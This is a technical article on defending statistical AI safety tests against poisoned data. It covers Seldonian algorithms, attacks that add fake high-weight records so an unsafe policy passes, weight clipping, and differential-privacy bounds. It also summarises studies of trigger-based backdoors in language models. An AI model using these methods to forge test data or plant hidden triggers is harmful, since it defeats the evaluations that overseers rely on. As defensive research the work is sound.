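# Differential Privacy and Bounded Sensitivity as Defences Against Poisoned Safety Tests

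## Safety tests, data poisoning and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record in a dataset can affect the result of a computation. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose records are in the dataset. If a published result would have been almost the same without your data, it reveals little about you. The same limit may also help against tampering. People who rely on data to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use have to consider that someone may have altered the data, and a computation should be hard to manipulate if no single record can change its result much. Statisticians and computer scientists have tried to state this idea precisely and prove it.

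### Safety tests

A safety test is a statistical decision rule that lets a system pass only if the data give enough evidence that it meets a stated safety requirement. The null hypothesis (the assumption kept unless there is enough evidence against it) is that the system is unsafe, and passing means rejecting that hypothesis. With too little data, even a very safe system fails.

Suppose a developer has to show that fewer than 5 percent of a chatbot's replies to some class of prompts are harmful. The developer draws 1,000 such prompts at random, graders mark each reply as harmful or harmless, and the chatbot passes if 38 or fewer replies are harmful. The cut-off is well below 50 because an unsafe chatbot can get a low count by chance. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 5 percent gives 50 harmful replies on average, but about 4 percent of the time it gives 38 or fewer and passes. This error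 is a false pass, which statisticians call a type I error. The level of the test, written α, is the highest false-pass probability its designer allows. Here α is 5 percent, and a cut-off of 39 would raise the false-pass probability above that.

Power is the probability that a safe system passes the test, and it depends on how safe the system is. In this example, a chatbot with a true rate of 3 percent passes about 94 percent of the time. A chatbot with a true rate of 4 percent also meets the requirement but passes only about 41 percent of the time.

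Researchers are building tests of this kind into medical systems. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that certifies a clinical policy only if an upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful actions in severe cases stays within a fixed limit. The bound comes from cases set aside for that purpose. Because the method tests many policies at once, it divides the permitted error among the tests, and a developer may then choose any policy that passes. A developer who adds new candidates after looking at the failures would need a new argument that the error rates still hold.

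### The Seldonian design

Much of the work on poisoned safety tests concerns one family of algorithms. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user of such an algorithm supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm a, given data D, must then satisfy

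Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α.

The user does not need to know the distribution of the data or the true value of g for any solution. In one example, Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students to predict university grades. Their algorithm kept the average prediction errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other with about 95 percent probability. Standard methods over-predicted for men and under-predicted for women. In another example, their algorithm chose insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. Across 200 trials, it never switched to a dosing policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, while the standard algorithm often did.

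A Seldonian algorithm usually splits the data in two. It searches one half for a promising candidate, using any optimisation method the designer likes, then uses the other half to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is zero or lower, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe by convention because the user can keep whatever was in place before. The split matters because a search over many candidates tends to pick one that looks safer on the search data than it is. The held-out data played no part in the choice, so they don't have this bias.

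A current use is the training of language models on people's comparisons of their replies, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and, separately, a cost model on judgements of harm. The candidate is a language model tuned for high reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit on its cost. For the safety test it answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the replies, and the algorithm computes

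upper bound = mean score + t × s / √m,

where m is the number of prompts, s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is a quantile of Student's t distribution set by α. In one experiment the team reserved 4,000 samples for this step, alongside a training set of 72,000.

They prove that the procedure returns an unsafe model with probability at most α. In 30 trials with a small model and α set to 10 percent, it never returned one. Thirty trials are barely enough to test a 10 percent rate, since an algorithm that failed one time in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of no failures. Every candidate in those trials also passed the safety test, so the trials include no case of the test stopping a bad model. "Unsafe" here means a high average score from the cost model, which is only as good as the human comparisons it is based on.

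*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that somebody else has already trained. The algorithm's final safety test can be applied more widely, since it requires only a fixed candidate and fresh data.

The proof by Chittepu and colleagues assumes that the held-out scores are independent draws from one distribution, that their mean is approximately normal, and that users in deployment send the same mix of prompts as in the test. An attacker who rewrites some of the held-out records deliberately breaks that independence.

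### The attacker

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, removing or replacing records in a dataset to change what someone computes from it. If the dataset has n records and the attacker can change at most r, the contamination fraction η is r/n.

The chatbot from the earlier example has a true harmful-reply rate of 5 percent, so it should fail the test, and without tampering it passes only about 4 percent of the time. An attacker who can see the graded replies replaces 12 harmful ones with harmless ones, altering 1.2 percent of the records. The chatbot now passes whenever the original count of harmful replies was 50 or lower, which happens about 54 percent of the time.

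The damage depends heavily on whether the attacker sees the records before choosing which to replace. If the same attacker had to choose the 12 records blindly, most of them would already be harmless, and the swap would lower the count by only 0.6 on average. Schrab and Kim (2024) formalise this contrast in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*. In the classical model, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each record comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − η and from some other distribution with probability η, so the bad records don't depend on the good ones. Schrab and Kim assume a stronger adversary, who selects up to r of the n records and replaces them with arbitrary values. The analyst has to fix r in advance, but it only needs to be an upper limit on the number of bad records.

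Adding twelve harmless replies, rather than replacing existing ones, would hardly move the chatbot's rate. But adding records is enough to defeat tests where a single record can carry a very large weight. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (NeurIPS 2020), Ozisik and Thomas studied an attacker who appends r fabricated records to the safety data. They found that one such record can break the safety guarantee of several Seldonian algorithms. They argue that replacing records poses much the same problem, because once the attacker has chosen which r records to remove, the remaining decision is which r to add.

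Their attacker knows the dataset, the candidate, the confidence level and the exact formula of the test. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and grey-box if it falls in between. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but analysts work with white-box ones because a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker also holds against the others.

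An attacker could also poison the data to make a safe system fail the test. Ozisik and Thomas set that case aside because it does not let an unsafe system pass, though it reduces the test's power and can be expensive.

### Poisoned test data and poisoned training data

The attacks described so far alter the data used in the safety test, so the test gives a wrong measurement of an unchanged system. Attackers can instead poison the system's training data, which changes the system itself, and the test may then measure it accurately. NIST reserves the term "data poisoning" for attacks on training data, but here it covers both kinds of attack.

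Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) show in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker may need to poison very little training data. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. The attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

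Ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor of this kind because the test prompts do not contain the trigger. Every test record could be genuine, and the rate of harmful replies on those prompts could really be low. Limiting the influence of each test record would not reveal the backdoor. Differential privacy can help only if developers apply it during training, in which case the guarantee applies to the trained model.

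A Seldonian algorithm uses one half of its data to choose a candidate and the other to test the candidate's safety, and an attacker can target either half. Poisoning the first half can make unsafe candidates more common, but Ozisik and Thomas note that it does not raise the probability that a given unsafe candidate passes, as long as the safety data is clean. If an attacker adds r records before the split, they can reach both halves, and in the worst case all r land in the safety data. The scheme of Chittepu and colleagues is also vulnerable through the cost model used to grade the test, because that model is trained on harm comparisons. Poisoned comparisons could teach it to score a harmful reply as harmless.

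### Sensitivity and differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbours if they contain the same number of records and differ in exactly one. The sensitivity of a statistic, Δ, is the most its value can change between two neighbours. For a count, Δ is 1. For a histogram, Δ is 2 if we sum the changes across all bars, because changing one record can lower one bar by 1 and raise another by 1. For the mean of n scores between 0 and 1, Δ is 1/n.

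The maximum is taken over all possible datasets, so an analyst can calculate Δ before seeing any data and an attacker cannot change it. Changing one record moves the statistic by at most Δ, so changing r records moves it by at most rΔ. If scores have no upper or lower limit, Δ is infinite for their mean, and one bad record can shift the mean by any amount. The standard remedy is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with that limit.

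In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, used sensitivity to define how much noise privacy requires. They called their criterion ε-indistinguishability; the later journal version by Dwork and colleagues has the name that stuck, ε-differential privacy. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for all neighbours X and X′ and every set S of possible outputs,

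Pr( M(X) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( M(X′) ∈ S ).

Under ε-differential privacy, changing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε makes this limit stricter, and at ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data. Many practical systems use a looser version that adds a small constant to the upper bound on the probability.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives the example of randomised response, a 1965 survey technique for sensitive yes-or-no questions in which coin flips decide whether people answer truthfully. Respondents give their true answer three times in four, which corresponds to an ε of the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have since deployed differential privacy, and NIST has published guidelines for checking vendors' claims about it.

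Dwork and colleagues also introduced the simplest way to meet the definition, now called the Laplace mechanism. It computes the statistic and adds random noise y with density proportional to e^(−|y|/b), where the scale b equals Δ/ε. The density peaks sharply at zero and falls off at the same exponential rate on both sides. Changing one record shifts the whole curve sideways by at most Δ, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε.

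With a count (Δ = 1) and ε = 0.5, the scale is 2. The variance of Laplace noise is 2b², as Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy* records, so the standard deviation here is about 2.83. (The 2006 paper gives the scale itself as the standard deviation, which is a slip.) Now apply this noise to the chatbot's count of harmful replies and pass the chatbot if the noisy count is 38 or lower:

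| Harmful replies in the data | Passes without noise | Probability of passing with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | yes | 70% |
| 38 | yes | 50% |
| 39 | no | 30% |
| 40 | no | 18% |
| 41 | no | 11% |

Without noise, one altered record can turn a certain failure into a certain pass, at the step from 39 to 38 in the table. With noise, the same alteration raises the probability of passing from 30 to 50 percent, a factor of 1.65 (e^0.5). No single step can raise the probability by a larger factor.

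Even when nobody attacks, the noise raises the false-pass probability of a chatbot with a true rate of 5 percent from about 4 to about 5 percent. The designer therefore has to lower the cut-off, which makes some safe systems fail.

### The question in precise form

Write φ for a safety test with level α on clean data, and m for an attack: any rule that takes the honest dataset X and changes at most r of its n records. The attacker may look at all of X before choosing. If the test adds noise, the attacker does not see the noise in advance. Given a finite sensitivity Δ or a privacy parameter ε, is there a number α′, computable beforehand, such that

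Pr( φ(m(X)) = pass ) ≤ α′

for every unsafe system and every such attack m? The probability is over the honest draw of the data and any noise in the test. If α′ is no larger than the level the designer wanted in the first place, the test withstands poisoning of size r. If α′ comes out at 1, the bound is true and useless.

A test that fails every system would trivially solve the problem as stated. Schrab and Kim observe that when r equals n, a robust test can never reject its null hypothesis, and Ozisik and Thomas observe that any test becomes secure if the bar for passing is infinitely high. A defence is therefore useful only if safe systems still pass with a number of records that someone could feasibly collect.

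## How far a single record can move a safety test

The chatbot test counts every record once, but many tests of decision-making systems weight their records very unequally. Ozisik and Thomas worked out how far one fake record can move the result of such a test.

Ozisik and Thomas study policies, which are rules that set the probability of each action in each situation, such as a rule for choosing insulin doses. Suppose a hospital has n records of treatment under its current policy and wants to know whether a new policy would do at least as well, without trying it on patients first. Each record is a trajectory, which lists the situations, actions and rewards of one episode in order. The return G of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards discounted, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's value is its average return, written V_old for the current policy and V_new for the new one. The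 new policy is unsafe if V_new is below V_old. It passes the safety test if a lower confidence bound on V_new is at least V_old, which Ozisik and Thomas treat as known.

### Importance sampling

The records come from the current policy, so their plain average estimates V_old. To estimate V_new from the same records, the analyst gives more weight to the trajectories that the new policy would produce more often. This is importance sampling. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the weight of a trajectory as its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's own randomness is the same under both policies and cancels, which leaves

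w = product over all steps of (probability of the action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the current policy).

If a trajectory has two steps, and at each step the new policy takes the recorded action with probability 0.8 and the current policy takes it with probability 0.4, then w is 2 × 2 = 4. The average of w × G over the n records is an unbiased estimate of V_new, as long as the current policy has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

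*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies a variant of this method to logs of AI agents. Its weights compare how often the new policy and the logged policy visit a situation and take a given action there. The paper warns that large weights make the estimate imprecise when the logged policy rarely did what the new one does often.

A second version, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

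estimate = (sum of w × G) ÷ (sum of w).

The result always lies between 0 and 1. It is usually biased in finite samples, but it tends to be more accurate in practice and needs less data.

The safety test then subtracts a margin for chance. By the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, if n independent values lie between 0 and b, their true mean is, with probability at least 1 − α, no lower than

L = average − b × h(n), where h(n) = √( ln(1/α) / 2n ).

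For the unweighted version b has to be w_max, the largest weight that any possible trajectory could have. For the weighted version b is 1. (Dividing by a shared total makes the terms depend on one another, so the inequality does not strictly apply, and the weighted test has no proven level even on clean data.)

With 1,500 records and α at 5 percent, h(n) is 0.0316. Because of this difference in b, the weighted test subtracts about 0.03 from its estimate, while the unweighted test subtracts 0.0316 × w_max. Once w_max exceeds 32, the unweighted test subtracts more than the whole range of returns, so even a perfect new policy would normally fail it.

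### The attack and the largest rise it can cause

Ozisik and Thomas prove that L increases with both the weight and the return of an added record. The best attack is therefore to find the trajectory with the largest possible weight, give it a return of 1, and add r copies of it.

An attacker can find the record with the largest weight, w_max, by searching for the situation and action where the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's is highest. If that ratio is above 1, the attacker repeats the pair for the full length of an episode. With a highest ratio of ρ and an episode of τ steps, w_max is ρ^τ. Even if the new policy is never more than twice as likely as the old one to take an action, the weight can reach about a million in 20 steps.

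Such a trajectory may be impossible in the real environment. A conference reviewer suggested to Ozisik and Thomas that a model of the environment might identify the few trajectories that do not fit the rest. They replied that the analyst usually does not know how the environment works, and that rare but genuine events, which matter a lot in this kind of learning, can also look fake. Any screening would have to rely on knowledge of the domain.

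To measure how well a test withstands the attack, they ask how far the bar for passing would have to rise to keep false passes at the original level. They call this property α-security; since α is the level here, κ will stand for its constant. A test is secure with constant κ against r added records if, for an unsafe new policy and every attack m on the data D,

Pr( L(m(D)) ≥ V_old + κ ) < α.

A smaller κ is better. Any κ at least as large as the biggest rise in L that an attack can cause will do. (For the weighted test, which has no proven level to preserve, they require only that the attacked test with the higher bar passes no more often than the clean test with the original one.)

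For the unweighted test the calculation takes a few lines. Let S be the sum of w × G over the genuine records. Before the attack,

L = S/n − w_max × h(n),

and after it,

L = (S + r × w_max)/(n + r) − w_max × h(n + r).

The gap between the two is widest when every genuine return is zero, so that S = 0. Ozisik and Thomas cannot rule out such a dataset in advance, so they take it as the worst case:

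κ = w_max × ( h(n) − h(n + r) + r/(n + r) ).

Nearly all of the bracket comes from r/(n + r), the share of records that are fake. The rest is a small gain for the attacker, because a larger dataset has a narrower margin. For one fake record among 1,500 genuine ones, the bracket is about 0.00068, which would be harmless if weights could not exceed 1. But κ reaches 1 when w_max is about 1,480. A policy that is twice as likely to take some action reaches that weight in an episode of 11 steps, and at 20 steps κ is about 710.

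Values lie between 0 and 1, so a κ of 1 or more raises the bar too high for any policy to pass. The reviewer asked whether a κ that large is pointless. It is pointless as protection, and the published paper acknowledges that the formula usually gives 1 or more for standard tests, so an attacker can make the worst policy look like the best.

The weighted test has a different formula:

κ = h(n) − h(n + r) + r × w_max/(w_min + r × w_max),

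where w_min is the smallest possible weight. This never goes much above 1, because the estimate itself cannot exceed 1. It comes close to 1 very easily, though. In the worst case the genuine records have a combined weight of only w_min, and one fake record takes over almost the entire average.

### One record and forty-nine

Ozisik and Thomas tried the attack in two simulated settings. One was a three-by-three grid in which an agent starts in the top-left corner and earns a reward for reaching the bottom-right corner, with a smaller reward the later it arrives. The other was a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. In this simulator, a policy draws two settings for a calculator that sets insulin doses before meals, and it loses reward when blood glucose moves away from its best level. Each diabetes record involves a single draw, so its weight is not a product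 over many steps.

In each setting they chose a new policy that was worse than the current one. Averaged over 10,000 runs per policy, the current policy had a value of 0.797 on the grid and the new one had 0.728. For diabetes, the values were 0.218 for the current policy and 0.145 for the new one. They then generated 1,500 genuine trajectories, added fake ones, ran the test, and repeated this 750 times.

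The weighted test broke after one fake trajectory in both settings. The unweighted test broke after 49 in both, or 3.2 percent of the enlarged dataset. The bad policy passed in almost none of the trials before that point and almost all of them after it. The paper compares the 49 records to a morning's data from a misconfigured insulin pump.

The unweighted test is no sturdier than the other. Both its margin and the contribution of the fake records are multiples of w_max. When w_max is large, the genuine data hardly matter, and L turns positive as soon as the fake share r/(n + r) exceeds h(n + r). With 1,500 genuine records and α at 5 percent (one of the two levels they call typical), 48 fake records are too few, because their share is 3.10 percent and the margin is 3.11 percent. Adding one more raises the share to 3.16 percent, which exceeds the margin. The number of fake records needed therefore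 depends on the number of genuine records and the level, and would be the same for almost any two policies that differ enough, which is why two such different settings gave the same result.

With fewer than 49 fake records, the unweighted test resists attack because it rejects nearly every policy, good or bad. On the grid, the average lower bound eventually reached the order of 10^29, although the true value of the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1.

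The weighted test subtracts only 0.03, so it can distinguish a good policy from a bad one, but a modest shift in the estimate can also make its result wrong. In the diabetes setting, the attacker has to raise the estimate from about 0.145 to about 0.25, which is the current policy's value plus the margin. Genuine weights average 1, so the 1,500 genuine records have a total weight of about 1,500. One fake record with a return of 1 and a weight of about 210 is therefore enough to raise the estimate to 0.25.

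κ would rank the two tests the other way round, since it is just over 1 for the weighted test and can be astronomical for the unweighted one. Ozisik and Thomas warn against that conclusion as well. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how far apart the two policies really are and on how accurate the test is on clean data. They recommend κ for a narrower purpose: given two candidate policies and one test, a practitioner might prefer the candidate with the lower κ, which will tend to be the one closer to the current policy.

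### Clipping the weights

Their proposed defence, Panacea, replaces every weight above a limit c with c. The user states how many fake records to guard against and how large a κ is acceptable, and Panacea solves the earlier formula for the limit:

c = κ / ( h(n) − h(n + r) + r/(n + r) ).

With 1,500 genuine records and κ = 0.1, the limit is about 148 for one fake record and about 3.1 for 49 fake records. Knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker, because the best attack is still to add records with the highest weight and return available.

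Clipping was already widely used to reduce the variance of these estimates, according to *Double Clipping* (2023). But clipping for accuracy calls for a different limit than clipping for security. The limit for accuracy depends on the weights that actually occur in the data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that clipping at 50 changed nothing where a floor of 2 percent on the logged probabilities already kept weights at or below 50, and that it helped once weights could go higher. A limit for security must account for the largest weight an attacker could write into the data, even if no genuine record comes near it.

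Clipping changes the sensitivity Δ of the unweighted average from w_max/n to c/n, so replacing r records can move the average by at most rc/n. Panacea adds no noise, so the same data always produce the same verdict. The designer still has to allow for the remaining shift, for instance by raising the test's threshold. On clean data, clipping cannot make an unsafe policy look better under the unweighted test, because returns are never negative and reducing a weight therefore cannot raise the estimate. However, clipping can underestimate good policies whose advantage lies in actions the current policy rarely takes, since those trajectories have large weights.

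The results were uneven. The table shows how many fake trajectories it took to break each test, with attacks of up to 150:

| Test | κ given to Panacea | Diabetes | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | no clipping | 49 | 49 |
| Unweighted | 0.1 | no break | no break |
| Unweighted | 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| Unweighted | 1 | 53 | 55 |
| Unweighted | 5 | 49 | 50 |
| Weighted | no clipping | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted | 0.01 | 65 | no break |
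| Weighted | 0.5 | 65 | no break |
| Weighted | 1 | 1 | no break |

For the unweighted test, Panacea made a clear difference only at κ = 0.1. At κ = 0.5 the attacker needed 10 or 19 extra records, and at κ = 5 almost none. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees security only if the passing threshold is raised by κ, because the experiments left the threshold at V_old. Raising it by 0.5 would have put it at about 1.3 on the grid, too high for any policy to pass.

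The jump from 1 to 65 for the weighted test looks like the best result, but it has an awkward explanation. Here the limit comes from a different formula, with d for h(n) − h(n + r):

c = w_min × (κ − d) / ( r × (1 − κ + d) ).

When κ is 0.5 or less, this limit is below w_min, the smallest weight any record can have. Panacea then clips every record, genuine or fake, to the same weight, so the weighted average becomes a plain average of the returns. This average estimates the value of the current policy, and the new policy no longer enters the calculation.

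The results fit this account. If all the weights are equal, a direct calculation predicts that the test breaks at about 62 fake records for diabetes, close to the 65 that Ozisik and Thomas observed. Equal weights also explain why κ = 0.01 and κ = 0.5 gave the same figure. On the grid, the predicted break is at about 250 fake records, well beyond the largest attack they tried. In these settings the test withstands more poisoning because it rejects new policies regardless of their quality, even excellent ones. Ozisik and Thomas note that a lower limit makes the algorithm keep the current policy more often, but they ran no trials with a new policy that was better, so their experiments don't measure the test's power.

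The limit is this severe because the weighted estimate is a ratio. Capping the weights limits what one record adds to the numerator, but the sensitivity also depends on the denominator, and the formula allows for a dataset whose genuine weights add up to almost zero. In practice they add up to roughly n. A designer who could guarantee a reasonable minimum for the total could set a much higher limit.

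Ozisik and Thomas also gave Panacea the true number of fake records for every attack in these trials, an advantage a real user would lack. A user who guesses too low gets a limit that is too high. They suggest using known error rates for data-processing systems, which may work for accidental errors but is little help against an attacker who decides how many records to forge. One of the reviewers similarly noted that how realistic it is to know such a limit varies widely from one field to another.

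*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) does not need an estimate of r. It trains a classifier to compare trajectories with a small, vetted reference set, and gives more weight to those that resemble it. The reference set must then be protected. The method is for learning a policy from poisoned data rather than for testing one.

### Small changes to genuine records

An attacker may prefer to alter existing records slightly rather than invent extreme ones. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, studied this attack on five methods of estimating a policy's value from old data. Their attacker can alter a fixed share of the recorded steps, and can move the description of each altered situation only a limited distance from the true one.

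To find the most damaging set of steps to alter, an attacker would have to refit the estimator for every possible subset, which is infeasible. The attack instead uses influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that approximates how fast an estimate changes as one data point changes. This includes the indirect effect through any model fitted to the data. The attacker picks the steps with the largest influence and moves each as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the estimate. Because this method is approximate, the best possible attack does at least as much damage.

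The current policy's probabilities are unknown in this study, so the importance-sampling methods estimate them from the same records they weight. Altering one record can therefore change the weights of records the attacker did not touch. This undermines the c/n limit on sensitivity, which assumes that each record affects only its own term in the average. Weight clipping guarantees that limit only if the current policy's probabilities come from a source the attacker cannot alter.

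Lobo and colleagues already used a common safeguard, a floor of 0.01 on each estimated probability. The floor limits the ratio at one step to 100, but a trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps, so the attacker can still inflate it by pushing many probabilities towards the floor at once. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the error of per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward by the ratios up to that step, reached billions of percent. Bellman residual minimisation, which uses no importance weights, had an error of 343 to 441 percent in a simulation of HIV treatment.

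These figures are for changes of up to half the typical distance between two recorded situations, which is not tiny. The paper is inconsistent about what share of the steps the attacker altered, giving 3 to 5 percent in its introduction and 0.05 percent in one description of the results.

Weighted importance sampling, which a single record could defeat in the earlier experiments, was among the most resilient methods tested by Lobo and colleagues. Its error stayed below 1 percent in four of the five tasks but reached 100 percent in the fifth, a car-driving problem. Lobo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the total weight makes any one data point matter less. This is plausible when the attacker can only adjust genuine records and the weights stay comparable. It fails when the attacker can insert a record that outweighs all the others combined, because that record then determines most of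 the average. The two studies also measure different things, since Lobo and colleagues report errors in the estimate and do not run a pass-or-fail test with a confidence bound.

They also tried random changes of the same size, which caused hardly any error. Ozisik and Thomas had presented their attacker partly as a stand-in for ordinary mistakes, such as badly transcribed doctors' notes, and one reviewer wondered how much worse the worst case is than realistic data problems. Judging by this comparison, it is far worse, so a test that withstands random errors may still be vulnerable to deliberate ones.

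### Later tests

Later Seldonian methods have relaxed other assumptions about the data. *Conformal Policy Control* cites extensions to environments that change over time and to populations whose make-up shifts. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method of the second kind by Giguere and colleagues. The user supplies the proportions of each demographic group where the system will operate, or a range for them, and the safety test adjusts its upper bound accordingly. This protects against honest records from a different population, but not against forged records.

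Chittepu and colleagues' method for language models also assumes clean test data. Their main test has no importance weights, but it uses Student's t distribution and sets no limits on the harm scores. A forged record with an extremely low score lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. At a significance level of 10 percent, one such record makes the model less likely to pass, because the rise in the standard deviation has the larger effect on the upper bound. With two, the fall in the mean has the larger effect, so an attacker can push the upper bound as low as they like, however many genuine records there are. At a level of 5 percent, this takes three forged records.

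To lower the bound by 1 in a test with 4,000 prompts, two forged records would need scores of around −21,000, which a simple range check would catch. Clipping would limit such scores automatically, but it is harmless only at the low end, where raising scores to a floor makes the model look more harmful than it is. Lowering very high scores would hide harm. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version of their test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which already requires scores with known limits.

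A recent test for systems that rewrite their own prompts is in a better position, although it too assumes honest data. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses loops in which a language model proposes a revision and a separate rule decides whether to deploy it. The rule scores each revision on fresh, independently drawn test items and reveals only whether it accepted the revision. This secrecy keeps the proposer from tailoring its revisions to the test, but it does not stop an outsider from altering the items or their scores.

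Each item is either right or wrong, so altering r of the n items in a category changes the measured score by at most r/n. Hamm and Zhang prove that, with high probability, no category falls further below its starting score than a chosen tolerance plus twice the estimation error. Their proof compares an estimate of the starting version with an estimate of the current version. If an attacker can alter up to r of the items used for each estimate, the proof still works with 2r/n added to the permitted fall. When 1 percent of the items are corrupt, this adds two percentage points.

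## Why a private test resists a limited number of poisoned records

When Laplace noise is added to the count of the chatbot's harmful replies, altering one record can raise the probability of a pass by at most a factor of e^ε. An attacker who controls r records can raise it by at most a factor of e^(rε). The designer can allow for this by running the test at a stricter level.

### From one altered record to r

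Suppose an attacker replaces r records in an honest dataset X and so produces a poisoned dataset X′. Now make the same replacements one at a time. The result is a chain of datasets X₀, X₁, ..., X_r that starts at X and ends at X′, and each dataset differs from the one before it in a single record. Let p_j be the probability that the test passes the system when it runs on X_j. If the test is ε-differentially private, each step multiplies this probability by at most e^ε, so

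p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀, p₂ ≤ e^ε × p₁ ≤ e^(2ε) × p₀,

and after r steps

p_r ≤ e^(rε) × p₀.

This property is called group privacy. It holds even if the intermediate datasets in the chain look nothing like real data, because differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The attacker may also study all of X before choosing X′, since the inequality holds for any X′ within r replacements.

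The remaining step is to average over the honest data. If the system is unsafe and the test has level α₀ on clean data, then p₀ is at most α₀ on average, and the poisoned test passes the system with probability at most e^(rε) × α₀. A designer who can accept a false-pass probability of α therefore runs the test at

adjusted level = α × e^(−rε).

Schrab and Kim prove this for any valid ε-private test. The underlying idea is older, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou call it folklore in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023), crediting a 2009 paper by Dwork and Lei.

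With α at 5 percent and ε = 0.1, the adjustment is mild for a few records and severe for a hundred:

| Records the attacker can replace | Largest rise in the probability of a pass | Level at which to run the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 0.045 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 0.018 |
| 50 | 148 times | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 22,000 times | 0.000002 |

The earlier attacker replaces 12 harmful replies out of 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 10 replies, and the adjusted level is 0.05 × e^(−1.2), or about 1.5 percent. To reach that level, the designer must set the cut-off for the noisy count at about 12.7. A chatbot with a true harmful-reply rate of 5 percent then passes 1.5 percent of the time on clean data and 5 percent of the time under attack. The attack raises the pass rate by the full factor of e^1.2, so the bound is tight here.

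The same attack succeeded about 54 percent of the time against the original test. Much of the improvement comes from the lower cut-off rather than the noise, and Schrab and Kim also build tests that shift the cut-off without adding noise.

### Very small levels

The argument assumes that the test has the adjusted level on clean data. The normal approximation behind Chittepu and colleagues' safety test, for example, may be good enough at 5 percent but badly wrong at 0.0002 percent, because it tends to be worst in the far tails. Group privacy would then multiply a false-pass probability that was already too high.

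Schrab and Kim avoid this by using permutation tests, which compare a statistic with its values after random shuffles of the data. If the order of the records carries no information under the null hypothesis, these tests have the right level at every sample size. However, a permutation test with B shuffles cannot reject its null hypothesis at a level below 1/(B + 1), so a tiny level requires many shuffles. For r = 100 and ε = 0.1, the test needs about 440,000 shuffles to be able to reject at all. The condition in Schrab and Kim's power theorem requires about 36 million to also keep the chance of missing a real effect below 5 percent.

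### About 1/ε records, however large the dataset

Changing 1/ε records raises the probability of a pass by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, regardless of the dataset's size. Asi and colleagues show more generally that an ε-private estimation method withstands ln(1/γ)/ε changed records if the user accepts a failure probability 1/γ times as high. They also prove results in the other direction, from robustness to privacy, as does *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022).

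With ε = 0.1, the protected group is about 10 records, which is 1 percent of a dataset of 1,000 but only 0.01 percent of a dataset of 100,000. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), robust estimators typically tolerate the corruption of a constant fraction of the data, while privacy mainly concerns a single changed point. *Robust and Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2021) warns that readers "might be misled into thinking that privacy ensures robustness" because one outlier cannot change a private estimate much.

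A designer who wants to guard against poisoning of a fixed fraction η of the records has r = ηn, so rε stays constant only if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If ε = 0.1 gives enough protection against poisoning of 1 percent of 1,000 records, the same protection for 1 percent of 100,000 records requires ε = 0.001. The noise on the count then has a scale of 1,000 replies, which is one percentage point of the harmful-reply rate, the same as at n = 1,000. A larger dataset therefore reduces ordinary sampling error without reducing this noise.

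The alternative is to keep ε fixed and make the clean test extremely strict. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) show in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that a private method with failure probability β on clean data tolerates a contamination fraction of order ln(1/β)/(εn). This fraction stays constant as n grows only if β is exponentially small in n. In the example with 100,000 records and ε = 0.1, guarding against 1,000 poisoned records requires a level of about 2 × 10^(−45).

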